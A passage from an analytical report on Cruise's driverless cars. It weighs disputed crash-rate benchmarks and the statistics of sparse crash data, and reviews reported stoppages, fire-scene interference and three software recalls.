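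Because most crashes involve two vehicles, Cruise assumed that human drivers were the primary contributor in half of their crashes, rather than judging fault in each one. The 94 per cent reduction therefore compares about two collisions, which Cruise itself classified, with a human figure based on that assumption. If an outside reviewer had blamed the Cruise car for four more collisions, its at-fault count would have tripled and the reduction would have been 82 per cent, which is still large.

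The injury comparison has a similar weakness. For human drivers, Cruise counted crashes above a severity threshold of about 5 mph. In April it had defined injury risk for its own cars as a need for medical examination or treatment. If it kept using that definition for its cars, it was holding human drivers to a stricter standard.

### Why other analyses disagree

The estimate of 64.9 crashes per million miles is higher than the raw rate in either fleet behind it, which was 36.2 for Michigan's and 50.5 for Virginia Tech's. It can be higher because it accounts for crashes that each method missed. Some of the cars were in both fleets, so researchers could estimate the missed crashes from the overlap, using a statistical model that Cruise developed. Similarly, suppose two proofreaders check the same page, one finds 20 misprints and the other 15, and ten are on both lists. The second proofreader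 caught half of the first one's misprints, so the 15 are probably about half of the total, and the page has about 30.

The method depends on matching the two lists correctly. If someone failed to match five of the ten shared misprints, the estimate would double to 60. Chen and Shladover suspect a similar problem in the ride-hail study, where one crash may have counted as two because the records didn't quite line up. They also found it unclear how the researchers decided which crashes fell inside the study area, and say the researchers chose the higher of two possible rates. Double-counting crashes and choosing the higher rate would both make human drivers look worse.

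Chen and Shladover's own benchmark came from Uber's report to the CPUC for 2020, which listed 2,158 crashes in 139 million miles of trips in San Francisco, or 15.5 per million miles. The choice of benchmark completely changes the result, even if one accepts Cruise's count of its own collisions.

| Human benchmark in San Francisco | Crashes per million miles | Cruise, counting 23 collisions | Cruise, counting all 36 |
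|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's reports, 2020 | 15.5 | 48% more | 132% more |
| Michigan fleet, before adjustment | 36.2 | 36% fewer | about the same |
| Virginia Tech fleet, before adjustment | 50.5 | 54% fewer | 29% fewer |
| Combined estimate | 64.9 | 65% fewer | 45% fewer |

Uber's figure is probably too low for this purpose. Drivers don't report every scrape to Uber, while Cruise had to report any contact to NHTSA, however slight, which makes Cruise look worse in the comparison. But Uber's drivers worked all day, while the driverless cars mostly drove at night, when there was less traffic, and this makes the human drivers look worse. Nobody has measured either difference well enough to correct for it.

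Chen and Shladover calculated a much higher crash rate for Cruise than the company had, using reports to the two regulators from March 2022 to August 2023. They found 27 crashes in 461,045 miles of unpaid service (58.6 per million) and 17 in 266,021 miles of paid service (63.9 per million). Both rates are roughly four times Uber's, while Waymo's was slightly below Uber's. The Cruise mileage adds up to only 727,066, though the company had passed a million driverless miles by February 2023. If the crash reports covered more driving than the mileage reports did, the true rate was lower. Chen and Shladover say the sample is too small to settle whether the cars were safer than human drivers.

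Injuries may allow a fairer comparison, because people are less likely to leave them out of a report. About 24 per cent of Uber's crashes involved an alleged injury, or 3.7 per million miles. Cruise had two such crashes in the same study, or 2.8 per million miles. Because Cruise's figure is based on only two crashes, its true rate could have been several times higher or lower than Uber's, but the injury figures provide no evidence that Cruise was four times as dangerous.

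Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and a former NHTSA adviser, reached a figure between the others. Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025) reports that she put Cruise at up to about 30 crashes per million miles between December 2021 and November 2023, against 14 for ride-hail drivers and 2.2 for human drivers in general. Her figures combined testing with commercial service. She thought the car companies had driven too few miles for such comparisons to be scientifically valid, so she examined the causes of the crashes instead. In nearly half of the crashes at Cruise, Waymo and Zoox, another vehicle had hit the self-driving car from behind, often after the self-driving car braked for no apparent reason. Companies tend to blame the following driver for these crashes, so her finding is also relevant to how Cruise judged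 fault.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee was more favourable. He read Waymo's and Cruise's crash reports and counted 102 driverless crashes in roughly 6 million miles, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Driverless Cars May Already Be Safer Than Human Drivers* (2023). That is 17 per million miles, close to Uber's rate, but it combines two companies whose rates other researchers found to be far apart. The figure may also be too low, because for 2023 Lee relied on reports filed in California. Koopman later reported on his blog, Safe Autonomy, that 31 Cruise crashes from around July and August 2023 were in NHTSA's records but missing from the DMV's.

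### How much a million miles can prove

Some of this disagreement would remain even with perfect records, because a million miles contains few crashes. The simplest case is an event that hasn't happened at all. If it occurs at a constant rate r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(–rn), which falls to 5 per cent when rn is about 3. So after n miles without an event, one can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

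Cruise had no deaths in its first million miles. By the rule of three, its death rate was probably below 3 per million miles, or 300 per 100 million. The American average in 2024 was 1.19 per 100 million, according to Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error*. A careful driver would therefore be expected to cover a million miles without a death, but a driver 50 times as deadly as average would also be quite likely to do so.

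In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. They got 275 million miles, using an older and slightly lower death rate. The 2024 rate gives about 252 million (3 ÷ 0.0000000119). A single death would raise the requirement to about 400 million. Cruise's driverless fleet had covered just over 4 million miles by September 2023, and at that year's pace it would have needed about 50 years to reach 252 million.

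The rule assumes that the driver stays the same throughout, but Cruise kept changing its software. Its cars used fourteen major releases over the first million miles, an average of about 71,000 miles each. A release that caused no injuries over that distance could still have had a true rate of 42 injuries per million miles. At 23 collisions per million miles, each release would have had one or two, far too few to show whether it was better than the one before.

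Showing that a rate has fallen takes more data still. Suppose Cruise's first million miles brought 23 collisions and the next million brought 16. That 30 per cent drop could well be due to chance. If the true rate had stayed the same, each of the 39 collisions would have been equally likely to fall in either million, and a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time (p ≈ 0.3). By the usual 5 per cent standard, chance would be an unlikely explanation only if the second million had brought ten collisions or fewer.

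More miles would settle the matter. If the same two rates held for 4 million miles each, the counts would be about 92 and 64, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3 per cent of the time. That comparison needs 8 million miles, about twice what Cruise's driverless cars had driven by September 2023. The collisions that matter most, those with a meaningful risk of injury, were too rare for a useful comparison. Cruise had about three in its first million miles, and even if it had had none in the second, the p-value would have been 0.25.

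### Whether the driverless crash rate fell

Cruise never published a second million-mile comparison. The closest thing to a series over time comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurance-industry body. In its study *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that companies had sent to NHTSA and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They discussed any case on which fewer than two of the three agreed. This removed most of the trivial contacts without letting Cruise choose which crashes to exclude.

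They found 41 crashes of driverless Cruise cars that met or might have met this standard, three in 2022 and 38 in 2023. In nine of the 41, or 22 per cent, they thought the Cruise car was or might have been the primary contributor. This supports the company's claim that other drivers caused most of its collisions, although Cruise had blamed its own cars less often, in about two of 23 collisions.

Teoh and colleagues calculated no crash rate for Cruise, because among these companies only Waymo published the mileage they needed. Cruise's public claims allow a rough estimate. Cruise told the CPUC in December 2022 that its cars had passed 600,000 driverless miles, and by early September 2023 it had claimed more than 4 million, according to Newsio (2023). If the fleet kept up that pace until the DMV suspended its permits in October, it drove about 4.1 million miles in 2023. These figures give a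 rate of about 5 crashes per million miles in 2022 and about 9 in 2023.

The rate appears to have risen, but the first period had only three crashes, so a gap this large would appear by chance more than four times in ten. The cars also began driving in daytime traffic and in Austin and Phoenix, which could have raised the rate even if the software was improving.

The disengagement rate is the only mileage figure that clearly fell, and it includes just the disengagements that safety drivers and their employer chose to record in supervised cars. No public data show that the driverless cars crashed less often per mile as they drove more. Cruise presumably had crash and mileage data for each software release but did not publish them.

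## Stalled cars, blocked fire engines and other reported behaviour

Crash and disengagement figures leave out a car that blocks two lanes for twenty minutes without hitting anything. The public learned of such events from employees who talked to reporters, residents who called 911, firefighters' written reports and leaked company documents. Employees knew about near collisions that a safety driver had prevented. Residents could see that a car had stopped, but not why. Few of these people knew how many miles the cars had driven without trouble.

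GM's president, Dan Ammann, told Reuters that getting stuck on one scenario missed the point, which was the "total overall performance of the system" (Carrier Management, 2018). He was right that a list of faults doesn't give a failure rate, but a dated list can still show whether a fault came back after Cruise had dealt with it.

### What employees and test riders saw

In early 2018 The Information published *Inside Cruise's Bumpy Ride*, based on internal data and interviews with people who knew the test programme. The cars, which all had safety drivers, often swerved and hesitated. They sometimes slowed or stopped for a roadside bush or a pole between lanes. Cruise trimmed at least one bush before showing the cars to journalists. Engineers had written an algorithm for how far to creep into a junction before turning left, but the cars still had trouble completing the turn.

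Much of the hesitation came from the software basing its decisions on yes-or-no questions, such as whether there was any chance that a bicycle would end up in the car's path. On a crowded street the answer was nearly always yes, so the car waited.

Lane changes were another weakness. On 7 December 2017 a Cruise car began to move into the left lane behind a minivan, which then slowed down. The car gave up halfway, returned to its old lane and collided with a motorcycle that was passing it. The police blamed the motorcyclist for overtaking too early, and he sued Cruise. The company then told its safety drivers to take over and finish the lane change whenever a car tried to abort one. This made the test cars safer without changing the software, so it could not have helped a car with no driver.

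The same article also reported that moderate rain no longer grounded the fleet, that double-parked vehicles delayed the cars less, and that the cars cut off fewer pedestrians when turning right. Because the article was so critical of Cruise, its account of these improvements is fairly good evidence that engineers were fixing known faults.

The reporter, Amir Efrati, returned to the subject in June 2019 with *Technical Glitches Plague Cruise, GM's $19 Billion Self-Driving Car Unit*, which described a test ride that Honda's chief executive had taken that April. The software shut off abruptly during the ride, according to a summary by Industrial Equipment News (2019). Business Insider's *The GM-backed robo-taxi startup Cruise Automation is reportedly struggling* (2019) noted that other cars got stuck mid-trip and that some trips took 80 per cent longer than with a human driver. Near collisions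 were among the biggest problems. Cruise called them "safety critical events", according to Jalopnik's *GM's Cruise Self-Driving Prototypes Are Riddled With Technical Glitches, Safety Concerns*.

The leak also revealed how Cruise measured its progress. After a safety driver took over, engineers recreated the situation in simulation to see whether the car would have hit something. In *GM/Cruise leaks show them way, way behind Waymo*, Brad Templeton called the distance driven between these simulated contacts a good start and wanted more companies to use it. The measure excludes unnecessary takeovers, which the state's disengagement reports may include, but it depends on a realistic simulator. By this measure, Templeton estimated that Cruise was about a factor of ten behind the 2015 level of Google's project, now Waymo.

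### When the fleet lost its connection

Once Cruise removed the safety drivers, a car that stopped and could not reach remote staff might stay where it was. On the evening of 18 May 2022, the company lost contact with its entire fleet for 20 minutes, according to internal documents described in WIRED's *Cruise's Robot Car Outages Are Jamming Up San Francisco* (2022). Staff could not see where the cars were or talk to the riders inside. Cruise said the stuck cars had been able to move over using fallback systems.

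That month, someone who claimed to work at Cruise wrote anonymously to the CPUC. The writer alleged that the company lost contact with its driverless cars "with regularity", and that staff could sometimes recover them only with a tow truck. The writer also accused Cruise of taking too long to deal with employees' safety concerns, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Faces Scrutiny After Snafus*. The commission approved Cruise's first fares in early June and did not tell WIRED whether it had considered the letter beforehand. The allegations come from a single anonymous source, but the internal record of 18 May supports the main one.

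A larger failure followed on the night of 28 June, when nearly 60 cars lost contact with a Cruise server and stopped around San Francisco over a 90-minute period. The worst jam formed on Gough Street, a main one-way road, near its junction with Fulton Street. An eyewitness quoted by Silicon Republic estimated that up to 20 cars had stopped there, while the city later counted 13. They blocked several lanes, and Cruise's staff took almost two hours to arrive and drive them away. At another junction that night, stopped Cruise cars boxed in a paratransit bus and a driver named Calvin Hu, who escaped by driving over the kerb of the central reservation.

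Cruise apologised but at first said only that an "issue" had made some cars "cluster together", as quoted in Engadget's *A swarm of Cruise robotaxis blocked San Francisco traffic for hours*. It later blamed the connection between the cars and their remote advisers. In March 2023 GM and Cruise described remedies to NHTSA and said they had seen no cluster of similar scale since.

The city's records are a partial check on that claim. In a filing to NHTSA, the City and County of San Francisco (2023) listed the occasions since September 2022 when several Cruise cars had caused trouble together. The largest group listed before the company's statement was six cars. Groups of eight or more followed on 11 and 12 May 2023, and ten cars stopped in the narrow streets of North Beach on 11 August. The remedies may have worked for a time, but large clusters came back.

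Cruise first blamed the North Beach jam on limited mobile bandwidth, caused by a music festival more than four miles away. On 16 August it said instead that a pedestrian had deliberately touched a car, which then stopped as if it had crashed. City officials doubted that this explained cars stuck on two streets. If the first explanation was right, the fleet still had the weakness that had stopped it in June 2022, whereas the second would mean that Cruise may have fixed that weakness but another fault caused the same kind of jam.

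A failed server or a crowded phone network can stop many cars at once, so a larger fleet can cause larger jams even if each car fails no more often per mile. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had taken several rides with Cruise, told WIRED that companies run into "all sorts of things that didn't happen at a smaller scale".

### Fire scenes and fallen wires

Emergencies create road situations that are rare in ordinary driving data. On 5 April 2022, a fire engine heading to a large fire tried to pass a double-parked rubbish lorry in the oncoming lane, but a Cruise car was in the way. The car had stopped to give way but could not pull over because of parked cars. A human driver might have reversed, but the Cruise car did not move. The city said that this had slowed the response to a fire in which people were hurt.

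Two months later, on 12 June, a Cruise car ran over a fire hose in use, according to *Protest of Cruise LLC Tier 2 Advice Letter (0002)* (2023) by the SFMTA, the city agency that manages streets and runs the buses and trams. On 21 January 2023 another car drove into a fire scene and approached the hoses on the ground. Firefighters could not stop it until they smashed a front window. Any software changes Cruise made after the June incident did not prevent this one.

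On 21 March 2023 the city warned of extreme wind and possible power cuts. Around that time, two empty Cruise cars drove through a blocked-off junction and became entangled in fallen trolleybus wires. Cruise had said the year before that its cars pulled over in conditions they couldn't handle, but this depends on the software detecting those conditions in time, which it evidently failed to do here.

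Five months later, the emergency services still considered this a problem. In slides for a CPUC meeting on 7 August, the city's fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, and colleagues asked the companies to make their cars better at perceiving caution tape, cones and wires (Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues, 2023, *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders*). Error mining may have helped little, because it looks for road users who moved in unexpected ways, and tape or a hanging wire has no path to predict.

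On 17 August 2023, a week after the CPUC allowed all-day fares, a fire engine with its lights and siren on collided with a Cruise car at a junction. Cruise said that its car had entered on a green light and identified the engine almost as soon as it came into view, but had trouble predicting the engine's path because the engine was in the oncoming lane to get past a red light. The car braked too late to avoid the collision. Fortune (2023) reported that Cruise then agreed to halve its fleet in the city. By Cruise's account, the car's perception had worked but its prediction had failed, and prediction was the part of the software that the Continuous Learning Machine was meant to improve.

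Cars could be slow to leave an emergency even when there had been no collision. On 26 July 2023 it took 30 minutes to direct one out of an active fire scene, and two days later firefighters needed 17 minutes to clear another. Firefighters can wave or shout to a human driver, but they often couldn't communicate with a Cruise car from outside. They instead had to send a message over the city's emergency radio system to a remote adviser, who might then need several exchanges with the car before it moved.

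Cruise maintained that its cars understood people directing traffic, but San Francisco's police, fire and transport staff said they saw the opposite every day. Officials in Austin had a similar complaint, despite the cars' experience with traffic officers in San Francisco. They logged 12 near misses with Cruise cars between July and November 2023, and the police noted that the cars could not recognise hand signals that contradicted the traffic lights. The fire department asked Cruise to keep its cars away from the area around one station.

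Federal investigators saw less danger in stopped cars. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), none of the stoppages the agency reviewed led to a crash or an injury. The agency thought the risk depended heavily on where a car stopped and how visible it was. Firefighters worried about people waiting for help elsewhere. Nicholson and colleagues pointed out that a fire can double in size in a minute and that delay also matters in a heart attack. NHTSA's finding does not answer this concern, because a patient whose ambulance arrives late would not appear in a crash report about the car that blocked it. But nobody has shown that a Cruise car made a patient or a fire victim worse off, and the injuries in the April 2022 fire might have happened even without the delay.

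### Children and open pits

In November 2023 the news site The Intercept published extracts from Cruise's internal safety assessments, covering dangers that had not yet caused a known injury. Cruise had estimated that, with the fleet it had then, one of its cars would drive into an empty open pit about once a year and into a construction pit with people in it about once every four years. If Cruise ran twice as many cars on similar streets without fixing the problem, both would happen twice as often.

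The documents also raised doubts about whether the cars were safe around children. The Daily Beast's *Cruise Kept Driverless Cars on the Road Despite Issues Detecting Children* reported that in one test, a car detected a child-sized dummy and still hit it at 28 mph. TheStreet's *General Motors' Cruise defends itself from recent allegations* quoted another assessment, based on simulation, that could not rule out that a driverless car would have struck a child.

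Cruise said that the report misrepresented its work. In a statement quoted in Jalopnik's *Cruise Knew Its Robotaxis Struggled To Detect Children*, the company said its software had detected the children but had not classified them as children. This matters because the software treated children as less predictable than adults. A car that classifies a child as a small adult can still brake for her, but it may not slow down in case she runs into the road.

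The company also told Electrek that it had estimated the risk of hitting a child at one collision in 300 million miles, had since improved on that, and had never had such a collision on the road. The absence of collisions is very weak evidence for that estimate, because Cruise's driverless cars had covered only about 5 million miles. Even if the true risk had been ten times the estimate, there would have been about an 85 per cent chance of no collision over that distance. The estimate therefore rests on Cruise's tests and simulations, which outsiders could not check.

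According to one internal memo, Cruise had begun to respond to the problem differently, by running fewer driverless cars in the daytime, when more children are about. It considered this an effective way to reduce the overall risk without fixing the underlying fault. This was a sensible precaution, but an outsider could easily have mistaken the lower risk for better software.

### Whether the problems became less common

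San Francisco noticed a rise in 911 calls about Cruise's cars in late May 2022, CBS News reported. That September, the city sent its first count of incidents to NHTSA in response to GM's request to build a car without a steering wheel. The count included 28 incidents from 911 calls and another 20 from social media. Later counts covered more kinds of behaviour and drew on more sources.

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Number |
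|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, from 911 calls | 29 May to 5 September 2022 | Driverless cars failing in the street | 28 |
| SFMTA | 29 May to 31 December 2022 | Unplanned stops, mostly by Cruise cars | 92 |
| City and County of San Francisco | April 2022 to 16 August 2023 | Stops and bad driving by Cruise cars | 431 |
| Fire Department | 2023, up to 7 August | Written reports of interference, Cruise and Waymo | about 50 |
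| Fire Department | Up to 16 August 2023 | Written reports of interference, Cruise only | more than 43 |
| Austin | July to November 2023 | Near misses with Cruise cars | 12 |

Monthly reports rose. If about 90 of the 431 date from 2022, the city received roughly 13 a month in the last seven months of that year and 45 a month in 2023. But the fleet also grew. Cruise began its paid service with 30 cars and had hundreds in San Francisco during 2023, according to Michigan Public's *Driverless car startup Cruise's no good, terrible year* (2023). The company's public claims suggest about 600,000 driverless miles by December 2022 and about 3 million more by mid-August 2023. On those figures, the rate fell from about 150 reports per million miles to about 110.

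This apparent improvement is uncertain. The mileage includes other cities but the reports don't, so if the cars drove a quarter of their 2023 miles in places such as Austin and Phoenix, the 2022 and 2023 rates would be about equal. But the 2022 rate would have been higher, and the fall larger, if the city had collected reports then as it did in 2023. In 2022 it relied mainly on members of the public, few of whom were around to see the cars, which mostly drove at night. By 2023 it was also tracking reports from transit drivers, firefighters and street workers, and counting bad driving as well as stoppages.

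Many incidents were never counted. School crossing guards and traffic officers could not leave their work to write reports. When NHTSA opened an inquiry in October 2023 into Cruise cars that had hit or nearly hit pedestrians, it cited four incidents, two of them from videos posted on Reddit, according to 404 Media's *Feds Have No Idea How Many Times Cruise Driverless Cars Hit Pedestrians*. In comments to the CPUC in mid-2023, SFMTA said that the records the state required were too poor for either the city or the commission to evaluate the incidents properly.

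Counts from a single group of observers avoid some of these problems, but they conflict. Transit drivers reported a steady two incidents a month involving Cruise cars in 2023 while the fleet's mileage grew, which hints at a falling rate per mile. But there were only about a dozen reports by the end of June, mostly from a period when Cruise's paid service ran late at night, when there were few buses to block. Firefighters filed more reports about Cruise in the first 16 days of August than in all of July, which had been the highest month until then. The cars may have obstructed them more often, or the public argument over the CPUC's vote may have prompted firefighters to report more incidents.

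Cruise told the CPUC that its staff had to retrieve cars after 177 unexpected stops between 1 January and 18 July 2023, with an average retrieval time of 14 minutes. If the cars drove 2 to 2.5 million driverless miles in that period, that is one retrieval every 11,000 to 14,000 miles. For 2022, Cruise had reported one disengagement every 95,900 miles in its supervised cars. Cruise also gave NHTSA a rate of retrievals per 1,000 miles, but the number is blacked out in the public copy of its answer.

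Most stops did not require a retrieval, and even Cruise's own records of those stops may have covered too short a period to show a trend. NHTSA asked for documentation of every minimal risk condition in 2022. Cruise replied that it kept data only briefly on those that ended without a retrieval, and it supplied about six weeks of that data.

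## Three years of faults and fixes in the recall filings

Safety defects left a fuller public record than stoppages, because federal law requires a manufacturer to report them. NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020), the rule that governs recall filings, requires a report within five working days of the decision that a defect affects safety. Either the manufacturer or the agency can make that decision, but the manufacturer writes the report. The report must identify the vehicles, describe the defect and the danger, give a dated account of the events that led to the decision, and explain the planned remedy. The rule does not require test results showing that the remedy works.

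Cruise fixed the fault in each recall with a software update. Cruise and GM owned every car, so there were no customers or dealers to notify. By the time Cruise filed each of the reports below, it had already updated the cars it was driving.

Cruise also had to estimate what percentage of the recalled units had the defect. It entered 100 per cent each time because every copy of a software release is the same, whereas a manufacturing defect might affect only 2 per cent of recalled airbags. The figure therefore does not show how often the fault caused trouble. The standard form has a separate field for the cause of the defect. That field reads "NR", for not reported, in Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022) and in the forms from 2023 and 2024, although Cruise described what went wrong under other headings.

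Besides a November 2023 recall over what its cars did after a crash, recorded by NHTSA (2023), Cruise filed three reports.

| Date filed | Cars | Fault | Recalled software in use | Collisions Cruise linked to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2022 | 80 | Wrong prediction during a left turn | 13 May to 5 July 2022 | 1 |
| 3 April 2023 | 300 | Wrong prediction of a bendy bus | 12 January to 25 March 2023 | 1 |
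| 9 August 2024 | 1,194 | Hard braking with someone close behind | June 2021 to May 2024 | 8 |

The number of cars rose because the fleet grew, and it says little about how serious each fault was.

### A left turn on Geary Boulevard

On 3 June 2022, the day after the CPUC approved paid rides, a driverless Cruise car heading east on Geary Boulevard began a left turn into Spruce Street. The turn was unprotected, meaning the car had a green light but no green arrow and had to give way to oncoming traffic. An oncoming Toyota Prius was travelling at about 40 mph in a 25 mph zone, in a lane for buses and right-turning vehicles.

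Cruise's software predicted that the Prius would turn right, into the same side street and the path of the Cruise car. A safety feature called the reflexive planner braked hard to avoid a head-on collision, and the Cruise car stopped partway through its turn. The Prius went straight and hit the Cruise car's right rear side. People in both vehicles received treatment for apparently minor injuries, according to the company's crash report to the DMV, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *Report of a Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* (2022).

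It's debatable whether the software was at fault. Cruise argued in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) that the car had faced two risks and taken the one less likely to end in a serious collision. The company added that the police had put most of the blame on the Prius driver, and that it was filing the report because NHTSA had suggested it. According to the blunter description on NHTSA's website, quoted by Carrier Management, the software could "incorrectly predict another vehicle's path" or react too little when a road user suddenly changed course. Both accounts may be right. Braking made sense if the Prius was about to turn, but its speed was a clue that it might not, because a car doing 40 mph would have had to slow sharply to make that turn.

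Cruise responded by disabling unprotected left turns across the fleet and shrinking the area where the cars drove. This protected people immediately, but only because the cars no longer attempted the difficult maneuver. On 6 July the company installed a new software release, and then gradually re-enabled the turns.

As evidence that the repair worked, Cruise wrote that the new software would have chosen a different path and avoided the crash. It presumably learned this by rerunning the crash in simulation, but gave no details or results. The release was a routine update that improved prediction "in various ways", beyond this one situation. In a statement quoted by Euronews (2022), the company said its cars were now "even better equipped to prevent this singular, exceptional event".

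To support the word "singular", Cruise said its driverless cars had made more than 123,560 unprotected left turns before the update, with one crash of this kind. Because such crashes are so rare, it is very hard to confirm on the road that the repair worked. If the update had changed nothing and the true rate had stayed at one crash in 123,560 turns, the cars would still have had a 37 per cent chance (e^–1) of making their next 123,560 turns without such a crash.

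By the rule of three, Cruise would have needed about 370,000 turns (3 × 123,560) without a crash of this kind to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate had fallen below one in 123,560. That is three times as many as its driverless cars had ever made. One crash during those turns would have raised the number needed to about 586,000.

The starting figure is uncertain too, since a single crash in 123,560 turns is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about one in 22,000 to one in 4.9 million. The count also appears to include turns made with older software, but Cruise recalled only the release of 13 May, which had been in use for three weeks when the crash happened. If that release had made a fifth of the turns, its crash rate would have been about one in 25,000.

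### The bus crash and the January release

The crash of 23 March 2023 is the clearest regression in Cruise's public record. An articulated city bus, with two sections connected by a flexible joint, pulled out of a stop in front of a driverless Cruise car. The car's software perceived both sections at first and recognised that the bus could bend. Then the bus moved into the car's lane, and its rear section hid the front section from view.

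The software kept estimating where the hidden front section of the bus was going and predicted that the rear would follow it. When the bus slowed down, the software still predicted that both sections would keep going, even though the rear was visibly slowing. The car braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph, according to Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*, but nobody was hurt.

Tracking objects that are out of sight is normally a strength. A driver who sees a child walk behind a parked van should remember that she is there. But the software wrongly relied on its estimate of the hidden half of the bus over what its sensors detected of the other half. A cruder model that treated the back of the bus as one solid object might well have braked in time.

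Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) traces the fault to a software release of 12 January. The fault remained in the next release, dated 9 February, and was in about 300 cars by the time of the crash. Cruise's cars encountered buses like this every day, so the company must have had many recordings to test against. But the error occurred only when the car saw both sections of the bus, then lost sight of the front one, and the bus then slowed down close to the car within a few seconds. Evidently no test before the January release exposed it.

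On 25 March, two days after the crash, Cruise installed an update on every affected car. Its tests indicated that this specific fault would not recur. This is better evidence than Cruise gave in 2022, because the company had identified exactly how the fault occurred and which piece of software introduced it. Engineers could check whether the new version still made the same wrong prediction in the same situation, though Cruise did not publish the results.

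The company's evidence that the fault was rare is weaker. Cruise noted that its cars had driven over a million driverless miles with no other collision of this kind. But by its own count, more than half of the first million came before the January release introduced the fault, so those miles couldn't have revealed it. Cruise also ran simulations in which similar crashes were extremely unlikely, and these are more relevant if they varied the right conditions.

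Later driving provides weak evidence that the repair worked. Judging by Cruise's public mileage claims, the fleet drove very roughly half a million driverless miles with the fault, and about 3.4 million more between the update and the suspension in October. None of its later recalls concerned articulated vehicles. If the fault had stayed in the software and caused just one crash over all those miles, the chance of that crash coming in the first half-million would have been about one in eight. That favours a real repair, but the chance is well above the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance.

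Repairing a whole fleet in two days is impressive, since carmakers can't replace a faulty part that quickly. Cruise's post presented rapid improvement across the fleet as one of the great benefits of automated cars over human drivers. But software updates can also spread mistakes. The January release gave every car that ran it the same fault in driving around buses, whereas one human driver's bad habit doesn't spread to other drivers.

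Updating the software quickly also leaves less time to look for side effects. Cruise said it tested and validated the update before installing it, but it evaluated the update further as part of an investigation that continued until 29 March. The cars therefore drove with the new software for four days before the company had finished studying it. There is no sign that this caused harm, and leaving a known fault in place for those days could easily have been worse.

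The case became public because the car hit something. A regression that only made the cars hesitate, or that engineers caught before a crash, might not have led to a filing, so outsiders cannot know how many of Cruise's other releases introduced faults.

### Hard braking with someone close behind

Hard braking took much longer to deal with than the bus fault. NHTSA opened an investigation in December 2022 after three crashes in which a Cruise car braked hard as another road user approached quickly from behind and hit it. A safety driver was on board each time, and two people were hurt. The agency closed the investigation 20 months later.

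Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) gives several reasons for the braking. The software could misjudge where a close follower was about to go. For example, if a cyclist rode up behind the car, the software might wrongly predict that he would swing out in front of it. The car would brake to avoid him, and he would hit the back of it. The sensors could also lose precision because the follower was so near. In other cases, the car braked for a supposed danger ahead that had nothing to do with the follower.

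These faults are in different parts of the software, and Cruise did not report how many crashes each one had caused. It addressed them with updates to perception, prediction and planning throughout 2023 and during the pause that followed the October crash. The recall covered all software from June 2021 until supervised driving restarted in May 2024. ABC News' *US closes one of 2 probes into behavior of GM Cruise* reported that Cruise had fixed the problem, but in the filing Cruise claimed only that the updates had "significantly reduced the risk".

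That is a claim about a falling rate, and NHTSA had asked for most of the data needed to test such a claim. In a request with a deadline of 28 February 2023, NHTSA told Cruise to report, for each car and each month from June 2021 to December 2022:

- how many miles the automated system drove, with separate totals for supervised and driverless cars
- how often the system braked harder than 0.4g, which would stop a car from 30 mph in about 23 metres
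- how often it did so at least partly because of a road user beside or behind the car

The agency also wanted the date of every relevant software change. With the same figures for 2023, an analyst could have calculated braking events per mile and compared the rates in the months before and after each update.

NHTSA published much less. Its closing summary gives a total of 7,632 hard-braking events, but not the miles driven or the monthly counts. The agency selected the events by thresholds such as the rate of deceleration, "without regard to the appropriateness of the braking". The total isn't a count of errors, because it would include justified hard stops, such as one for a child.

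NHTSA concluded that Cruise's cars had contributed to ten reported crashes. Four of them injured a vulnerable road user, a category that includes pedestrians and cyclists. Cruise counted eight collisions that might be related to the fault. Insurance Journal (2024) reported the ten crashes but also wrote that none of the incidents NHTSA had analysed led to a crash or injury. That finding applied only to the stalled cars, which NHTSA examined in the same investigation.

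In February 2024, Cruise told NHTSA that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers did, and that software updates had significantly reduced such braking. In July the agency asked Cruise to file a recall based on those updates so that it could close the investigation. Cruise agreed to file but disputed the need for a recall. The two sides seem to have agreed that the braking had become less common, but they disagreed about whether the remaining or earlier braking amounted to a safety defect.

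NHTSA's acceptance of the data is some evidence that the rates fell after the updates, because its investigators saw far more than the public did. They had also collected information from five other operators of automated cars, so they could compare Cruise with them. But neither the agency nor the company published the rates before and after the updates, so nobody else can tell whether they fell by 20 per cent or 90 per cent.

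Several missing details could change what the result means. Cruise didn't say where the cars were driving, and a move to streets with fewer cyclists and tailgaters would also have reduced hard braking. It didn't explain how it decided that braking was "unexpected", a narrower category than braking above 0.4g and one that depends on someone's judgement. It also didn't identify the human drivers it used for comparison.

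A lower braking rate could even mean that the cars had become less safe. Engineers can cut false alarms by making a car slower to brake, but the car may then react too late to real dangers. To rule this out, an outsider would need to see how often the cars failed to brake when they should have. In the Geary Boulevard crash, the reflexive planner braked because it predicted a head-on collision, and in a similar case that prediction could be right.

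The timing also limits the evidence. Cruise discussed its data with NHTSA on 29 February and 9 May 2024, but it had stopped all driving after the October crash and did not resume supervised automated driving until mid-May. The road data it showed could therefore cover only updates made before the pause. For later updates, Cruise must have relied on simulation or other tests away from normal service.

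NHTSA's *Software May Cause Unexpected Braking* (2024) noted that Cruise had updated its supervised test cars and would repair the driverless ones before they returned to service. The driverless cars never returned, so the complete remedy was never tried in the taxi service it was meant for.

NHTSA can choose to check a remedy after a recall. Fortune (2024) described how the agency questioned Tesla about an earlier recall of Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that needs a human at the wheel. It asked whether Tesla had tested that its changes worked, and how many drivers had switched on a function that the update did not activate automatically. Koopman said that he "struggled to believe" there was much analysis proving the changes would improve safety. In Cruise's case, NHTSA closed the investigation based on the recall and its analysis of the available data, including Cruise's, and reserved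 the right to act if new circumstances arose.

### Whether repairs carried over to new situations

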